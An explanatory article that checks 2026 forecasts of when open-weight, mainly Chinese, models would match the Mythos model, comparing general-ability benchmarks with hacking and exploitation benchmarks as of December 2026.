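Several forecasters predicted when other models would match Mythos. In April 2026, Mollick thought that only three companies had a model of this kind and that Chinese models, possibly open ones, could catch up within nine months, according to Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities*. In June, he expected open models of Mythos class within four to eight months, or between October 2026 and February 2027.

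The forecasting group Sentinel expected an open model with Mythos-level capabilities on 15 December 2026 on average, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028, according to a reader of its blog. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *some ideas for what comes next may* that, after conversations with most of the Chinese developers, he did not expect one in 2026. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Mowshowitz would have bet against Z.ai matching Fable 5 by then.

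Whether these forecasts came true depends on what "Mythos class" means. On 5 December 2026, the answers were as follows.

| Meaning | State of open models | Mollick's June forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General ability equal to Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, with weights out on 4 November | Correct, after just under five months |
| Hacking ability equal to Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 was far behind in July, and Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro on purpose | Undecided until February 2027 |

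The first result follows from Raschka's dates, which imply that Fable 5 scored less than K3.1 Pro's 337 points. Mollick was most impressed that Fable 5 could work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long, which the index does not directly measure. K3.1 Pro also did worse on private tests than on public ones, so it may fall short of Fable 5 on unfamiliar work. However, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it outranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October.

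The second meaning is closer to what had alarmed governments. In June, *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) claimed that this had already happened, citing a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. But an attacker must also exploit the bugs, and Epoch AI concluded that month that Mythos was a big jump in exploitation, while it was unclear whether it was ahead of the trend in discovery. On ExploitBench, which tests exploitation, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

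On general ability, Tang was right about China, although Moonshot had reached that level and Z.ai had not. Lambert's prediction was wrong on that measure. But he had described Mythos as an achievement in software engineering and cybersecurity, and his prediction still held in cybersecurity with less than four weeks of the year left.

Sentinel's forecasters later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027, a level they called "Fable-level". K3's preliminary score in July was 155.5. This forecast need not contradict their earlier average date of 15 December, which leaves plenty of room for a match months later. But the new forecast concerns general ability, which open developers had been matching within months, and a model could reach 160 without the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.
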